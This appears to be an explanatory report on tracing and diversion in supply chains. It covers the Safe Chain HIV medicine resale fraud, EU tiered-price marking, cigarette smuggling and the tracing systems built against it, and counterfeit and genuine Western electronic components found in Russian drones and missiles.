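The brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd co-owned Safe Chain Solutions, a medicine wholesaler in Maryland. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* describes how they bought HIV medicines from at least five black-market suppliers, who had obtained them through "buyback schemes" with patients. One supplier testified that he bought bottles from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and posted the bottles in cardboard boxes, one of them a nappy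 box and some taken from the rubbish.

Safe Chain used falsified paperwork to sell the bottles to pharmacies. Between April 2020 and September 2021 the brothers paid over $92.8 million for more than 28,000 bottles, or about $3,300 each, and resold them. Pharmacies dispensed the medicine again, and Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid for it. In many cases an insurer had presumably already paid for the same bottle.

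Some bottles did not contain the medicine on the label, and pharmacies reported this to Safe Chain as early as August 2020. One patient took what he thought was his HIV medicine and lost consciousness for 24 hours. The bottle contained Seroquel, an anti-psychotic drug. The Miami Herald quotes a text message in which Charles Boyd told his brother that a bottle with the wrong medication had arrived "sealed" from Gentek, a Connecticut supplier. Gentek sold Safe Chain more than $42 million of black-market HIV drugs. If Boyd's description was right, a pharmacist who checked only the seal could have missed the substitution.

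The Justice Department gave a total for all the bottles but only individual examples of altered ones, so the share with the wrong contents is unknown. A bottle bought back with its original tablets is a diverted genuine product, but it's also counterfeit in the broad sense that covers a worn chip sold as new, because Safe Chain passed off used stock as fresh. Nobody could vouch for how the previous owner had stored the bottle. A bottle filled with Seroquel is more clearly a fake, although it may still carry the maker's own label.

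The case involved one part of a wider trade. Gilead Sciences, which makes HIV medicines, named Safe Chain's owners in a civil suit. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, says Gilead accused 140 companies and individuals in 13 states of using forged tracing documents to sell fake and diverted medicines to pharmacies. Several criminal prosecutions followed.

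Published figures for the scheme differ. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Safe Chain owners Charles and Adam Boyd sentenced* (2026) (the headline gets Patrick's name wrong) gives 85,247 bottles worth more than $250 million. That is about three times the number of bottles in the Justice Department's account, and it may cover more sellers or a longer period. The Justice Department's *Owner of Pharmaceutical Company Pleads Guilty to Unlawful Distribution* gives $60 million for the scheme that a third owner, Adam Brosius, admitted to. For the Boyds, the safest figures seem to be those that prosecutors attribute to the trial evidence and court documents.

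Charles and Patrick Boyd were both convicted at a trial in Florida in October 2025 on seven counts, including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. On 13 March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18, and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. Brosius received 97 months, and one of Gentek's owners had already received 15 years in a related case. In April 2026 the Partnership for Safe Medicines listed the Safe Chain case as under appeal.

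### Could a scan have stopped the bottles?

A European pharmacist would probably have caught most of Safe Chain's bought-back bottles. The pharmacist who first dispensed each bottle would have retired its code, so the next scan would have failed, whatever the bottle contained. The rule on retiring codes was meant to stop traffickers from copying and reusing the codes of packs that pharmacists had already supplied, but it also makes the packs themselves harder to resell.

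The American number check would have been much less useful. If a pharmacist had asked the maker whether it had issued the number on a bought-back bottle, the maker could truthfully have said yes. Checking the bottle's sales history was a better way to expose the scheme, because that history was forged. Suppose the maker sold a bottle to wholesaler A, which sold it to pharmacy P, and a patient then sold it to a supplier of Safe Chain. Safe Chain's papers would have to show a different route. An investigator who started from the maker would find the real sales to A and then to P, but nothing connecting P to Safe Chain.

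That search requires serial numbers on each sale record, which the law did not require companies to exchange until November 2023, two years after the scheme ended. Someone also has to become suspicious and ask for it. Safe Chain's customers had good reason to be suspicious, and some complained. One sent the brothers a photograph of the bottles and returned the goods to them. Safe Chain's compliance director also raised concerns repeatedly, but the brothers ignored her and failed to report numerous incidents to the FDA.

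The table below compares the checks for five kinds of pack that might reach an honest pharmacist, assuming the American package-level rules are fully in use.

| Pack | EU scan at the pharmacy | US number check with the maker | US search of earlier sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought back from a patient | Fails, because the first pharmacist retired the code | Passes if the number is intact | Shows an earlier sale to another pharmacy |
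| Never dispensed, but with its contents swapped | Code passes; the seal may show damage | Passes | Agrees if the swap happened at a recorded owner |
| Stolen from a lorry | Fails if the maker has reported the number | Number matches, but the maker should warn of a known theft | Breaks at the theft |
| Intended for another EU country | Passes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Labelled for a market outside the system | Fails if the code was never uploaded or an exporter retired it | Probably fails for lack of a valid US number | No genuine history in the US chain |

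Both designs depend on the pharmacist being honest. Safe Chain had to deceive its customers, so a reliable check at the counter would have hurt its business. A pharmacy that took part in the fraud could have skipped the EU scan, or bought the bottles without asking for their history. European authorities might then find the fraud by comparing the pharmacy's reimbursement claims with the codes it had retired. A claim for a pack with no matching retirement, or for a pack that another pharmacy had retired months earlier, would need an explanation.

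### Marking low-priced packs for their destination

A company may be willing to sell an HIV medicine in Africa for a small fraction of its European price, but only if the packs are not diverted to Europe. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline, a British maker of HIV medicines, reported that traders had resold in Europe medicines meant for African patients.

In February 2001 the European Commission already had a plan for "tiered pricing", under which companies charge the poorest countries less for key medicines, according to the preamble quoted in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2003/953* (2003). The regulation, which the Council of the EU adopted on 26 May 2003, made the destination visible on the product. It covered medicines for HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis and listed 76 destination countries (summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). *Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016) replaced it in June 2016 and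 is still in force.

*Regulation (EU) 2016/793* sets conditions, including one on price, that a medicine must meet before it can be listed as a tiered-priced product. Listed products must bear a permanent logo, and traders may not import them into the EU for commercial sale. Officials who suspect a breach may hold the goods while they check. Small amounts in a traveller's luggage for personal use are exempt.

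Unlike an ordinary authenticity mark, the logo lets a customs officer who sees it on a crate in Rotterdam tell that the goods are in the wrong place, without scanning a number or asking the maker for its sales records. It's also cheap enough to use in countries where pharmacies have no scanners. In the resale reported in 2002, it would have given customs a reason to stop any crate they opened and made it harder for wholesalers to claim that they didn't know where the goods came from.

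A logo cannot show who diverted a pack, because every pack of a listed medicine carries the same one, whether the maker sold it to a clinic in Senegal or a wholesaler in Kenya. The logo also does not help with packs in containers that customs never open, or with products whose makers did not ask for a listing. A smuggler may repackage the tablets, though this adds cost and leaves evidence of intent. The import ban applies only in the EU, so a trader could still send the packs to another rich country.

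It is hard to establish how much resale the marking prevented. Few seizures could mean that the logo deterred traders or that customs missed the packs. The law's renewal in 2016 is also weak evidence because it was a codification, which gathers existing rules into one text. A better test would compare the resale of marked packs with the resale of similar unmarked packs at the same price. It would need test purchases in European markets as well as customs records.

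Since 2019, code checks have added a second barrier, which makes the logo's own effect harder to isolate. If a pack made for an African country has no code in the EU repositories, a European pharmacist's scan will fail. An authorised repackager cannot legitimately give the pack a new code without first verifying an old one. The medicine could still reach a buyer who avoids pharmacies, or a pharmacy that does not scan it.

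## Cigarettes: a tracing system built against diversion

Cigarette tracing began as a response to diversion. In the 1990s, smugglers supplied Europe's black market mainly with genuine cigarettes from the large manufacturers, which would have passed an authenticity check. Officials therefore designed the later tracing systems to find where a genuine pack left the legal trade, which the EU medicines system does not try to do.

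### Exported untaxed and lost on the way

Tax makes up much of the price of a pack in Europe, but a country does not tax cigarettes that are only passing through. A manufacturer could ship American cigarettes to a warehouse in Antwerp, where a trader bought them for delivery to North Africa. Customs suspended the duties while a lorry carried the cigarettes across Europe, because the papers gave a destination outside the EU. A smuggler then unloaded the lorry before it left the EU, or put the cigarettes on a ship that met speedboats off the Spanish coast.

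Joossens and Raw (2000), in *How can cigarette smuggling be reduced?*, calculated that a smuggler could buy a container of 10 million untaxed cigarettes for $200,000 and sell it for about $2 million. They also reported that British customs estimated the revenue lost in 1999 at £1.4 billion from container smuggling, compared with £340 million from cross-Channel bootlegging and £50 million from air passengers.

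Some cigarettes did reach the country on the label and then came back. British exports to Andorra, which had 63,000 inhabitants, rose from 13 million cigarettes in 1993 to 1,520 million in 1997. That is about 66 a day for every resident, and Andorrans did not generally smoke British brands. The shipments so far exceeded any plausible demand that the problem was clear without scanning a pack.

A spokesperson for Gallaher, a British manufacturer, told the BBC in 1998 that the company sold legally to its distributors and could not control what later buyers did. The spokesperson added that cutting off the distributors would not help because smugglers would bring in another company's cigarettes. The claim about control is weak, since a company can see its own sales figures and stop shipping to Andorra, but the claim that smugglers would switch brands is harder to dismiss.

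Cigarette makers had less reason than whisky and perfume makers to look for their diverted goods. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* argues that manufacturers profit from the sale to the distributor whether or not the cigarettes later reach the black market, and that smuggling has helped them enter closed markets. An affiliate of the American company RJR Nabisco pleaded guilty to helping smugglers reroute export cigarettes into Canada and agreed to pay $15 million.

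### The missing third of world exports

Joossens and Raw estimated the size of this trade by comparing two sets of official statistics. Cigarettes do not keep for long, so traders hold small stocks, and the number that the world exports in a year should be close to the number it imports. Figures from the US Department of Agriculture for 1996 did not match:

1,107 billion exported − 707 billion imported − 45 billion for duty-free sales = 355 billion missing

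The missing cigarettes amounted to 32 percent of exports. The calculation shows that cigarettes are missing but not where they are. An internal British American Tobacco (BAT) document that Joossens and Raw cited gave a similar total of 318 billion "duty not paid" cigarettes (the industry's term for contraband), or nearly 6 percent of world sales.

Export and import statistics can differ for reasons other than diversion. The US National Research Council's *Measuring the Size of the Illicit Tobacco Market* (2015) lists wrong customs codes, time lags, mistakes about the country of origin and inflated invoices, and notes that other goods also show gaps. But recorded cigarette exports consistently exceeded imports by a wide margin, and the gap seemed to change when policies changed. The Council cites the economist David Merriman and colleagues, who found a similar gap and considered diversion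 the most reasonable explanation.

Cho, Bayly and Scollo (2019), in *How can the extent of avoidance and evasion be quantified?*, are less convinced, objecting that nobody has seriously examined whether countries record exports and imports in the same way. Some countries tax imported cigarettes by weight, and statisticians often convert the weight to a number of cigarettes by assuming that each weighs one gram. Cigarettes are lighter than that, so in Australia this conversion would undercount imports by at least 25 to 30 percent.

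If every importing country had undercounted by that much, true imports in 1996 would have been between about 943 billion and 1,010 billion cigarettes, and only about 50 to 120 billion would have been missing. This is an extreme case, because many countries count cigarettes individually and export figures may contain the same error. But it shows that the estimate of "a third" depends heavily on how customs offices record cigarettes.

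The comparison also misses cigarettes that never entered the legal export trade, such as those from illegal factories. By the early 2000s the recorded gap had shrunk to around 150 billion, but this may be because smugglers had changed their sources.

Trade figures for pairs of countries can suggest where to look for diversion. *We think globally*, a study of the Paraguayan manufacturer Tabacalera del Este, found that between 2001 and 2016 Paraguay recorded exports of 111.4 million cigarettes to the Netherlands, while the Netherlands recorded no imports from Paraguay. The mismatch makes the stated destination doubtful, but it does not show where the cigarettes went.

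### The 2004 agreement with Philip Morris

In 1992 Italy banned sales of Marlboro because officials believed that Philip Morris was complicit in smuggling the cigarettes. It lifted the ban for lack of evidence and signed a memorandum with the company instead. According to *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling* (2008), smuggled sales in Italy then doubled, from 8.4 million kilograms in 1992 to 17 million in 1998. A parliamentary committee concluded that the memorandum had created only "an illusion of good collaboration".

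Starting in 2000, the European Commission and ten member states sued Philip Morris and other manufacturers in New York over smuggling and money laundering. A judge dismissed the smuggling claims in 2002 because American courts need not enforce another country's tax claims, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2004. That July, Philip Morris International (PMI) and the EU settled with a 12-year agreement, which all 28 member states eventually joined. Japan Tobacco International, BAT and Imperial Tobacco later signed similar agreements.

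The European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016) describes what PMI had to do:

- put a unique barcode on every master case, a box of 10,000 cigarettes, and trace it as far as the first buyer;
- forbid first buyers to alter the markings;
- sell only to customers it had vetted, and only in amounts that matched retail demand in the intended market;
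- restrict cash and third-party payments, which can hide where money comes from.

The limit on amounts would have ruled out shipments like those to Andorra. The ban on altering marks covered the decoding that whisky producers had fought in court, but only at the first link in the supply chain. PMI also had to phase in codes on cartons and packs and make commercially reasonable efforts to trace later buyers.

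The agreement also made diversion cost PMI money. When customs officers seized at least 50,000 PMI-branded cigarettes at once, their government could notify OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, and PMI would inspect the goods. PMI owed nothing for counterfeits, but for genuine cigarettes it usually had to pay the taxes and duties that the state would have collected on a legal sale, even without proof that it was at fault.

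Customs already knew that the cigarettes were in the wrong place, so a finding that they were genuine was evidence of diversion, whereas in most trades where makers authenticate their goods such a finding is reassuring. This gave PMI a reason to call real cigarettes fake. The Commission found no evidence that PMI had done this, and one large member state had rechecked 124 findings by manufacturers without discovering an error. The Commission added that lying would have gained PMI little, because individual payments were often only a few thousand euros and its net revenue in 2014 was $29.8 billion.

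If the payments were too small to tempt PMI to lie, they also gave it little reason to prevent smuggling. They totalled €68.2 million by February 2016. PMI owed an additional four times the normal payment only if seizures of genuine cigarettes in one year exceeded 90 million, a threshold later raised to 450 million. PMI never owed this penalty, although member states reported seizing more than 90 million genuine cigarettes in each of 2006, 2007 and 2009. Seizures in the newer member states did not count towards the original threshold, and there were exceptions for cigarettes made before 2004. Most of the money PMI paid, about $1 billion in annual instalments, did not depend on seizures.

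### Fewer genuine cigarettes, but a stable black market

Member states reported seizing 116 million genuine PMI cigarettes in 2006 and 18.8 million in 2014. The Commission put the drop at around 85 percent and concluded that the agreement seemed to have achieved its aim, but acknowledged that it could not establish that the agreement had caused the drop.

The decline was uneven. Seizures rose to 123 million cigarettes in 2009, five years into the agreement, then fell to 59.5 million in 2010 and 26.7 million in 2011. PMI extended its tracing to many more markets over the years, which might explain the delay. But a standard container holds about 10 million cigarettes, so the 2014 total would fit in two, and one lucky search could change a year's result considerably.

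The Commission considered several other explanations. Smugglers may have split their cargo into loads below the reporting threshold of 50,000 cigarettes. The Commission had limited data on these loads but thought them minor compared with the largest seizures. Customs services may have been searching less, but total cigarette seizures fell only from 4.53 billion in 2005 to 3.36 billion in 2014, a proportionally much smaller drop. Prices, smokers' tastes and controls in the countries of origin could also have contributed.

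According to the Commission, a plausible explanation was that tighter supply controls and stronger enforcement had pushed smugglers towards other products. Many had moved to "cheap whites", brands that typically have no legal distribution in the EU and come mostly from factories outside it. Cheap whites made up eight of the ten most-seized brands in 2013 and almost all of the more than 600 million cigarettes that member states seized with OLAF's help in 2015.

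The agreement may therefore have reduced smuggling of PMI's own cigarettes but not smuggling overall. Illicit volumes stayed broadly stable while the legal market shrank, and the Commission concluded that public health had not benefited.

It also admitted that it had underinvested in checking PMI's compliance. OLAF had two full-time staff for all four manufacturers' agreements, while PMI's factories and distribution channels spanned more than 100 countries. In March 2016 the European Parliament (2016) voted 414 to 214 for a resolution calling on the Commission not to renew the agreement. Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016) reports that the Commission told PMI on 5 July that it would not seek an extension. The agreement expired that month.

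### The WHO Protocol and the EU register

By then governments were planning tracing systems that would cover every manufacturer. The World Health Organization's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, a treaty in force since September 2018, requires its parties to license the trade and make firms vet their customers. Article 8 covers tracing, and one of its stated purposes is to help governments determine where products were diverted, according to *Status of the tobacco product tracking and tracing system* by the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac.

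Under Article 8, every pack and outer package must carry a unique, secure, non-removable mark. The mark must contain or lead to information on when and where the pack was made, on which machine and during which shift. Investigators must also be able to find the intended market, the first customer independent of the manufacturer, that customer's payment records, and storage and shipping details.

The treaty requires less further down the chain, where firms must identify later buyers only if those buyers are known. Tobacco Tactics' *Track and Trace*, from a research group at the University of Bath, says tracing follows a product to the point where all taxes have been paid. According to the WHO FCTC, the tobacco convention to which the Protocol belongs, national systems are to exchange data through a global information-sharing point, and the parties created a working group at their first meeting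 to develop it.

The EU's system is more detailed. It has covered cigarettes since May 2019 and other tobacco products since 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018) sets out the messages that firms must send as a pack moves:

1. The factory obtains pack codes from an independent issuer and reports when it has applied them. The European Commission (2018) explains in a leaflet that the code includes the place and date of manufacture and the destination.
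2. The firm gives each carton, case or pallet its own code and links it to the packs inside, so that a warehouse can scan a pallet without opening it.
3. A firm that sends goods from a facility reports the dispatch, including where they are going.
4. The receiving facility reports their arrival.
5. Firms also report when they move goods between vehicles or break up a pallet, and they record orders, invoices and payments.

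Suppose a lorry leaves a French factory with 10 million cigarettes (500,000 packs of 20) for a wholesaler in Spain. If the driver sells the load on the way, the register will contain a dispatch but no arrival, and the authorities can notice the missing arrival before anyone finds a pack. If packs later appear on a market stall, the authorities can use their codes to trace them to that lorry. Under the 2004 agreement, PMI typically had no record of movements after the first buyer.

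The system tracks a pack only as far as the last firm before the first shop. Unlike a pharmacist, who retires a medicine's code, a tobacconist does not have to scan a cigarette pack. A shopkeeper could therefore resell legally delivered packs in a country with higher taxes without adding an entry to the record. An investigator who found one of these packs could still identify the last recorded supplier.

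Exports leave a larger gap because the EU exporter reports the dispatch, but the foreign customer doesn't have to confirm delivery. If smugglers bring the cigarettes back into the EU, the pack code can identify the exporter and the stated destination, but not necessarily who diverted them. Cigarettes made outside the EU for non-EU markets have no EU code. The Commission wrote in 2016 that such cigarettes made up a high share of the illicit products entering the EU.

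### What a tax stamp can show

Many governments put tax stamps on cigarette packs. A valid stamp shows that someone has paid the tax and, if it is hard to forge, that the pack is probably genuine. An ordinary stamp contains no record of who bought the pack or where it went next.

Stamps can still show that a pack is in the wrong place, because they usually identify a tax authority. In a South Bronx study described by the National Research Council, researchers examined discarded packs and found no stamp on 42 percent, counterfeit stamps on 15.9 percent, and evidence of tax paid outside the city on another 18.3 percent. But a Virginia stamp doesn't show whether a smuggler or a commuter brought the pack to New York.

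A missing stamp also does not prove that cigarettes in transit are illegal. Export cigarettes can lawfully travel without one because no local tax is due, and an unstamped pack becomes suspicious only when someone offers it for sale. An inspector who opens a lorry therefore needs to know whether the cargo is really going to another country.

Brazil has combined stamps with unique tracking numbers, which gives inspectors more information. But Cho and colleagues point out that the stamp tears when a smoker opens the pack, so researchers can't use the number on discarded packs. American stamps are often on the cellophane, which smokers throw away. The EU requires both a tracing code and a security feature that authenticates the pack.

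### Who should control the records

The manufacturers could claim useful experience, since they had built tracing systems before the law required them. PMI told the EU in 2014 that it traced master cases from almost everywhere in the world and expected to trace individual packs for 80 percent of its sales by the end of 2017. A government without a tracing system might find it quicker to adopt one of these than to build its own.

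But a system used to investigate manufacturers should not depend on them. A company that issued its own codes could produce extra packs without reporting them, and wholesalers' records would not show how many had left the factory. PMI had adapted its own pack code, Codentify, for tracing and licensed it free to its three main competitors. Critics saw this as an attempt to control the worldwide system, and *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* makes that argument at length.

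Under the Protocol, governments may not delegate their tracing obligations to the tobacco industry, and tracing officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. The EU lets manufacturers contract with data storage companies, but those companies must be independent.

The industry's competitors for this work have commercial interests too. In *How to Make Unique Identifiers for Tobacco Track and Trace Secure*, a trade body for tax-stamp companies urges governments to keep manufacturers away from the codes. Its members could profit from providing the alternative. Their security advice may still be right, but governments have reason to get independent advice before buying a system.

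### Estimates of the black market and who paid for them

A fair test of tracing would compare the number of genuine cigarettes on the black market before and after 2019. The available estimates are poorly suited to this comparison because they use different methods and cover different countries. The table gives several of them.

| Year and area | Illicit cigarettes | Who produced or paid for the estimate |
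|---|---|---|
| 2010, EU | 80.5 billion | Matrix Insight, for an EU health agency |
| 2010, 18 European countries | 6.5 percent of packs that smokers showed interviewers | Academic researchers in an EU-funded project |
| 2013, EU | About 58 billion | KPMG, for the tobacco industry |
| 2014, EU | 66 billion, or 13.3 percent of the market | Euromonitor, which sells market data |
| 2025, EU | 41.8 billion, or 10.3 percent of consumption | KPMG, with PMI's support |

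Industry funding is a reason for caution about KPMG's annual estimates. KPMG states in *Project SUN* (2016) that it prepared the study for BAT, Imperial, JTI and PMI and agreed its scope with them. The industry has an interest in high figures, which support its case against tax increases. Cho and colleagues note that the estimates have not been peer reviewed and rely on company data that outsiders cannot check.

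Some of its other estimates have been higher than independent ones. An industry survey of discarded packs in Warsaw found that 22.9 percent were not meant for the Polish market, while independent researchers estimated about 15 percent. In Britain, companies claimed that the illicit share had risen from 6 percent in 2007 to 16 percent in 2010, but independent data showed no change.

Counterfeits are the largest category of illicit cigarettes in KPMG's latest report, published in June 2026. *Illegal cigarettes reach a double-digit share in the EU* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports 18.3 billion counterfeits in 2025, or 44 percent of illicit cigarettes in the EU. The other 56 percent includes cheap whites as well as genuine contraband, so on these figures genuine contraband made up less than 56 percent. Before tracing, genuine cigarettes had dominated the black market.

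Interfax-Ukraine's report on the same study (2026) covers 38 European countries. Illicit consumption rose by 5.9 percent to 55.3 billion cigarettes, and counterfeits rose by 13 percent to 24.7 billion. More than half of the counterfeits were imitation Marlboros. The study received funding from Marlboro's maker, which would rather be seen as a victim of counterfeiting than as a source of contraband. Independent researchers could test the breakdown by examining a random sample of packs and publishing the results for each brand.

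### Cigarettes that never enter the register

A smuggler can avoid leaving a trail by buying cigarettes that no legal EU supplier registered. A factory in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, for example, openly produced Jin Ling, a cheap white, for smugglers to sell in the EU. A counterfeiter can set up a secret factory closer to the customers. KPMG's David Byrd said at the 2026 launch that criminal groups were moving production into the EU and near its richer markets, which makes the factories harder to find. The groups were also forging QR codes and tax stamps.

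An inspector who scans such a pack may find that the code is missing or invalid. That identifies the pack as illicit, but there may be no earlier sale to investigate and no known manufacturer to fine. A convincing copied code could direct suspicion at an innocent distributor. Tracing can't account for a pack that nobody registered, just as a list of AI chips would not reveal a chip that its maker had left off.

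Gallaher's prediction that smugglers would find another supplier therefore seems partly right. But smugglers may not replace all the supply they lose. In 1997 Spain, its neighbours and OLAF acted against smuggling from Andorra by sealing the border, patrolling mountain routes and pressing Andorra to outlaw the trade. Joossens and Raw report that contraband fell from 12 percent of the Spanish market in early 1997 to 5 percent by mid-1999. Legal sales rose from 78 billion cigarettes in 1997 to 89 billion in 1998, which suggests that many smokers returned to taxed packs.

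Spain achieved this before either the 2004 agreement or the EU register existed. Its customs service credited the use of intelligence, technology and international cooperation to target whole containers, and thought street sales were almost impossible to control. Customs officers can search a container for cigarettes of any brand, including unregistered ones.

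## Electronic parts: tests for fakes and genuine chips in Russian weapons

Most defences in the electronics trade target fakes, because a bad part can make an aircraft or a medical device fail. But most of the Western chips that investigators keep finding in Russian missiles and drones seem to be genuine. The problem is that they reached a buyer that export law was supposed to exclude.

### What a counterfeit part usually is

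Building a working copy of a chip is expensive, so counterfeiters often start with a real one. A recycler heats scrap circuit boards until the solder melts, pulls off the chips, cleans them and sells them as new. Heat, moisture or static electricity may have damaged them, and they have already used up part of their working life. Someone may also sand off the old markings and print new ones. This remarking can make an ordinary part look like one rated for military temperatures, or give a ten-year-old part a recent date.

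Overproduced parts come from a factory that makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the surplus itself. They can be physically identical to authorised parts, though the factory may not have run the final tests on them. Cloned parts are copies of another company's design, and are the closest to what people usually mean by a fake.

In each case the buyer mainly fears that the part will fail. A re-marked chip might pass a quick bench check and then stop working in the cold at high altitude, so the buyer is willing to pay for tests that could find it before it is installed.

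### How buyers guard against fakes

The simplest defence against counterfeits is to buy from the chip's maker or an authorised distributor. This isn't always possible. An aircraft can stay in service for decades after factories stop making its chips, and the people who repair it then have to buy from independent brokers.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has standards for dealing with counterfeit electronic parts. Under AS5553, equipment makers approve suppliers, ask for papers showing where a part came from, inspect what arrives, and quarantine and report anything suspect. AS6171 covers laboratory tests, with more testing for riskier purchases. A technician looks for sanding marks under a microscope and X-rays the package to compare its inside with that of a known good part. The laboratory may also open a few samples to read the markings on the silicon, or run them across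 their rated temperature range. A well-made overproduced chip could pass all these tests.

The US Congress ordered stricter rules for military contractors in its defence law for 2012. The resulting rules require contractors to buy from original makers and authorised suppliers where they can, and to have a way of tracking parts from the maker until the government accepts the finished product. They must inspect and test any part they cannot trace. Like the sales history of an American medicine, the tracking records stop at delivery.

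SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, based its T20 standards on serial numbers. The maker puts a hard-to-guess code on a product or its packaging, and a buyer asks an authentication service whether the code is valid.

Another method uses the small accidental differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. For instance, many memory cells tend to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern varies from chip to chip. Engineers call a circuit that exploits such differences a physically unclonable function. The maker records the pattern at the factory, and someone can compare it with a new reading later. Suppose the pattern covers 1,000 cells. The same chip might repeat 930 of the values, while a different chip would match only about 500 by chance, so a mix-up is very unlikely. This works even if someone has sanded off the label, but only if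 the maker took the first reading and kept it. (Some proposals for confirming the location of AI chips rely on the same idea.)

Infineon, a German chip maker, puts a secret cryptographic key in the chip at the factory, according to Erik Wood, who runs its product security and is quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The customer has to go online for a certificate before taking control of the chip's security, and then checks the chip's memory for anything that shouldn't be there.

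| Defence | Question it answers | Who runs it | Record after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised sources | Did the part come through the maker's own channel? | The buyer | The distributor's record of its own sale |
| AS5553 | Does the buyer have a sound process for avoiding fakes? | The equipment maker | None of later movements |
| AS6171 | Do the samples look and behave like genuine, unused parts? | A test laboratory | None |
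| US defence rules | Can the contractor trace the part to its maker, or show that it tested it? | The contractor, under government oversight | Ends when the government accepts the product |
| SEMI T20 | Is the code valid? | The maker and an authentication service | At most a log of queries |
| Manufacturing fingerprint | Is this the chip that the maker measured? | Whoever holds the factory readings | None, unless someone reads the chip again |
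| Infineon's key | Is this an Infineon chip that nobody has tampered with? | Infineon and its customer | Possibly the online request for a certificate |

The last row comes closest to a record of use, because Infineon could in principle see who activated the chip. But Wood described it as protection against tampering, and simple parts such as transistors have no security processor to hold a key.

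### Counting the parts in the wreckage

The first studies of Russian weapons used small samples. *Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 report by the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of them apparently from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). The KSE Institute's *Russia* (2023), by Ukrainian researchers and an international sanctions group, attributed 69 percent of 174 foreign components from three drone models to American companies.

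Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, published a larger study, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, with the export-control specialist Hayes (2025). CAR's investigators had inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022 and documented well over 12,000 components. They found the marks of about 300 companies on these components. One-third of the parts in Russian land-attack missiles and drones carried the mark of an American-owned company.

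In November 2026, Ukraine's Prosecutor General said investigators had identified more than 16,000 foreign-made components with the marks of companies from more than 30 countries, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, had published about 6,300 of them. These totals cannot be read as a trend, because RUSI counted distinct kinds of component, while CAR counted individual items, some of them made in Russia.

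Larger official numbers need more caution because they imply very different counts per weapon. The President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025) covers 549 weapons launched in a single night, which implies more than 180 foreign parts in each. But the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026) gives 35,000 parts for about 6,360 drones and missiles fired at the Kyiv region in six months, or about 5.5 each.

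The two figures can't both be totals for comparable weapons. Ukrainian intelligence found 112 foreign parts in one Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, and 294 in another, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* of February 2026. Judging by those counts, 35,000 is far too low to cover everything Russia fired, and may include only parts that someone examined. The 100,000 looks like an estimate, since nobody could have recovered every part from one night's attack.

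### How investigators judge that a part is genuine

CAR's teams photograph each component where they find it, enter its markings in a database and, where they can, ask the company named on the part about it. A mark alone proves little, because a counterfeiter would copy it. The report with Hayes acknowledges that makers have told CAR some of the parts are counterfeit, and Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* says that most are genuine, but neither gives a percentage.

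Manufacturers' answers about whether a part is genuine vary from part to part. Bosch told the German broadcaster DW that a fuel pump listed by HUR was "not a Bosch product" and might be counterfeit, but confirmed that a push-button switch from a Shahed was its own (Oshuev and Berdnyk, *Ukraine war*, 2026). In November 2026 Infineon said that a transistor from a newer drone, the Geran-4, was most likely counterfeit, according to The Insider's *New European components found in Russian drones and missiles* (2026).

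These companies know their products best, but they would also prefer to find that a part in a Russian drone is counterfeit rather than their own. Philip Morris had a similar reason to call seized cigarettes fake, and at least one government rechecked its findings. An independent laboratory could recheck a chipmaker's findings with the AS6171 tests if the part survived the crash.

A genuine part would pass the tests for fakes. A microscope would show original markings, an X-ray would show the right internal layout, and any factory key or fingerprint would match. The results would be the same whether the chip was in a washing machine or a missile. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus made this point to Semiconductor Engineering about a system flown from Canada to North Korea, saying the people who receive it "don't care so much about traceability". A Russian drone factory that buys from brokers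 might even run such tests itself.

### What the date codes show

Many chips carry a four-digit code for the year and week of manufacture. Investigators took a diode marked Vishay, an American company, from a Geran-4 drone shot down in August 2026. Its code was 2607, the seventh week of 2026. A microcontroller marked STMicroelectronics had the code 2606, and its inscriptions showed that it was assembled and tested in Malaysia. Of the drone's nearly 100 non-Russian components, 12 had readable dates. The Kyiv Independent lists seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

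If the markings are genuine, these dates rule out old stock as the source of those 12 parts. They also mean that the diode took at most about six months to get from the factory to a Russian assembly line and then to Ukraine. CAR found an even shorter interval in 2023, when a Shahed recovered on 22 April contained a converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January.

Dates on components can also show where Russia has replaced foreign parts. In a Kh-69 cruise missile built between April and June 2024, CAR found that 29 percent of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those dated 2023. This was only one missile, and CAR found a different pattern in drones. In a sample of 20 Shahed-type drones, it could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 were foreign. Nearly 600 others had no marking that CAR could use to identify the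 maker.

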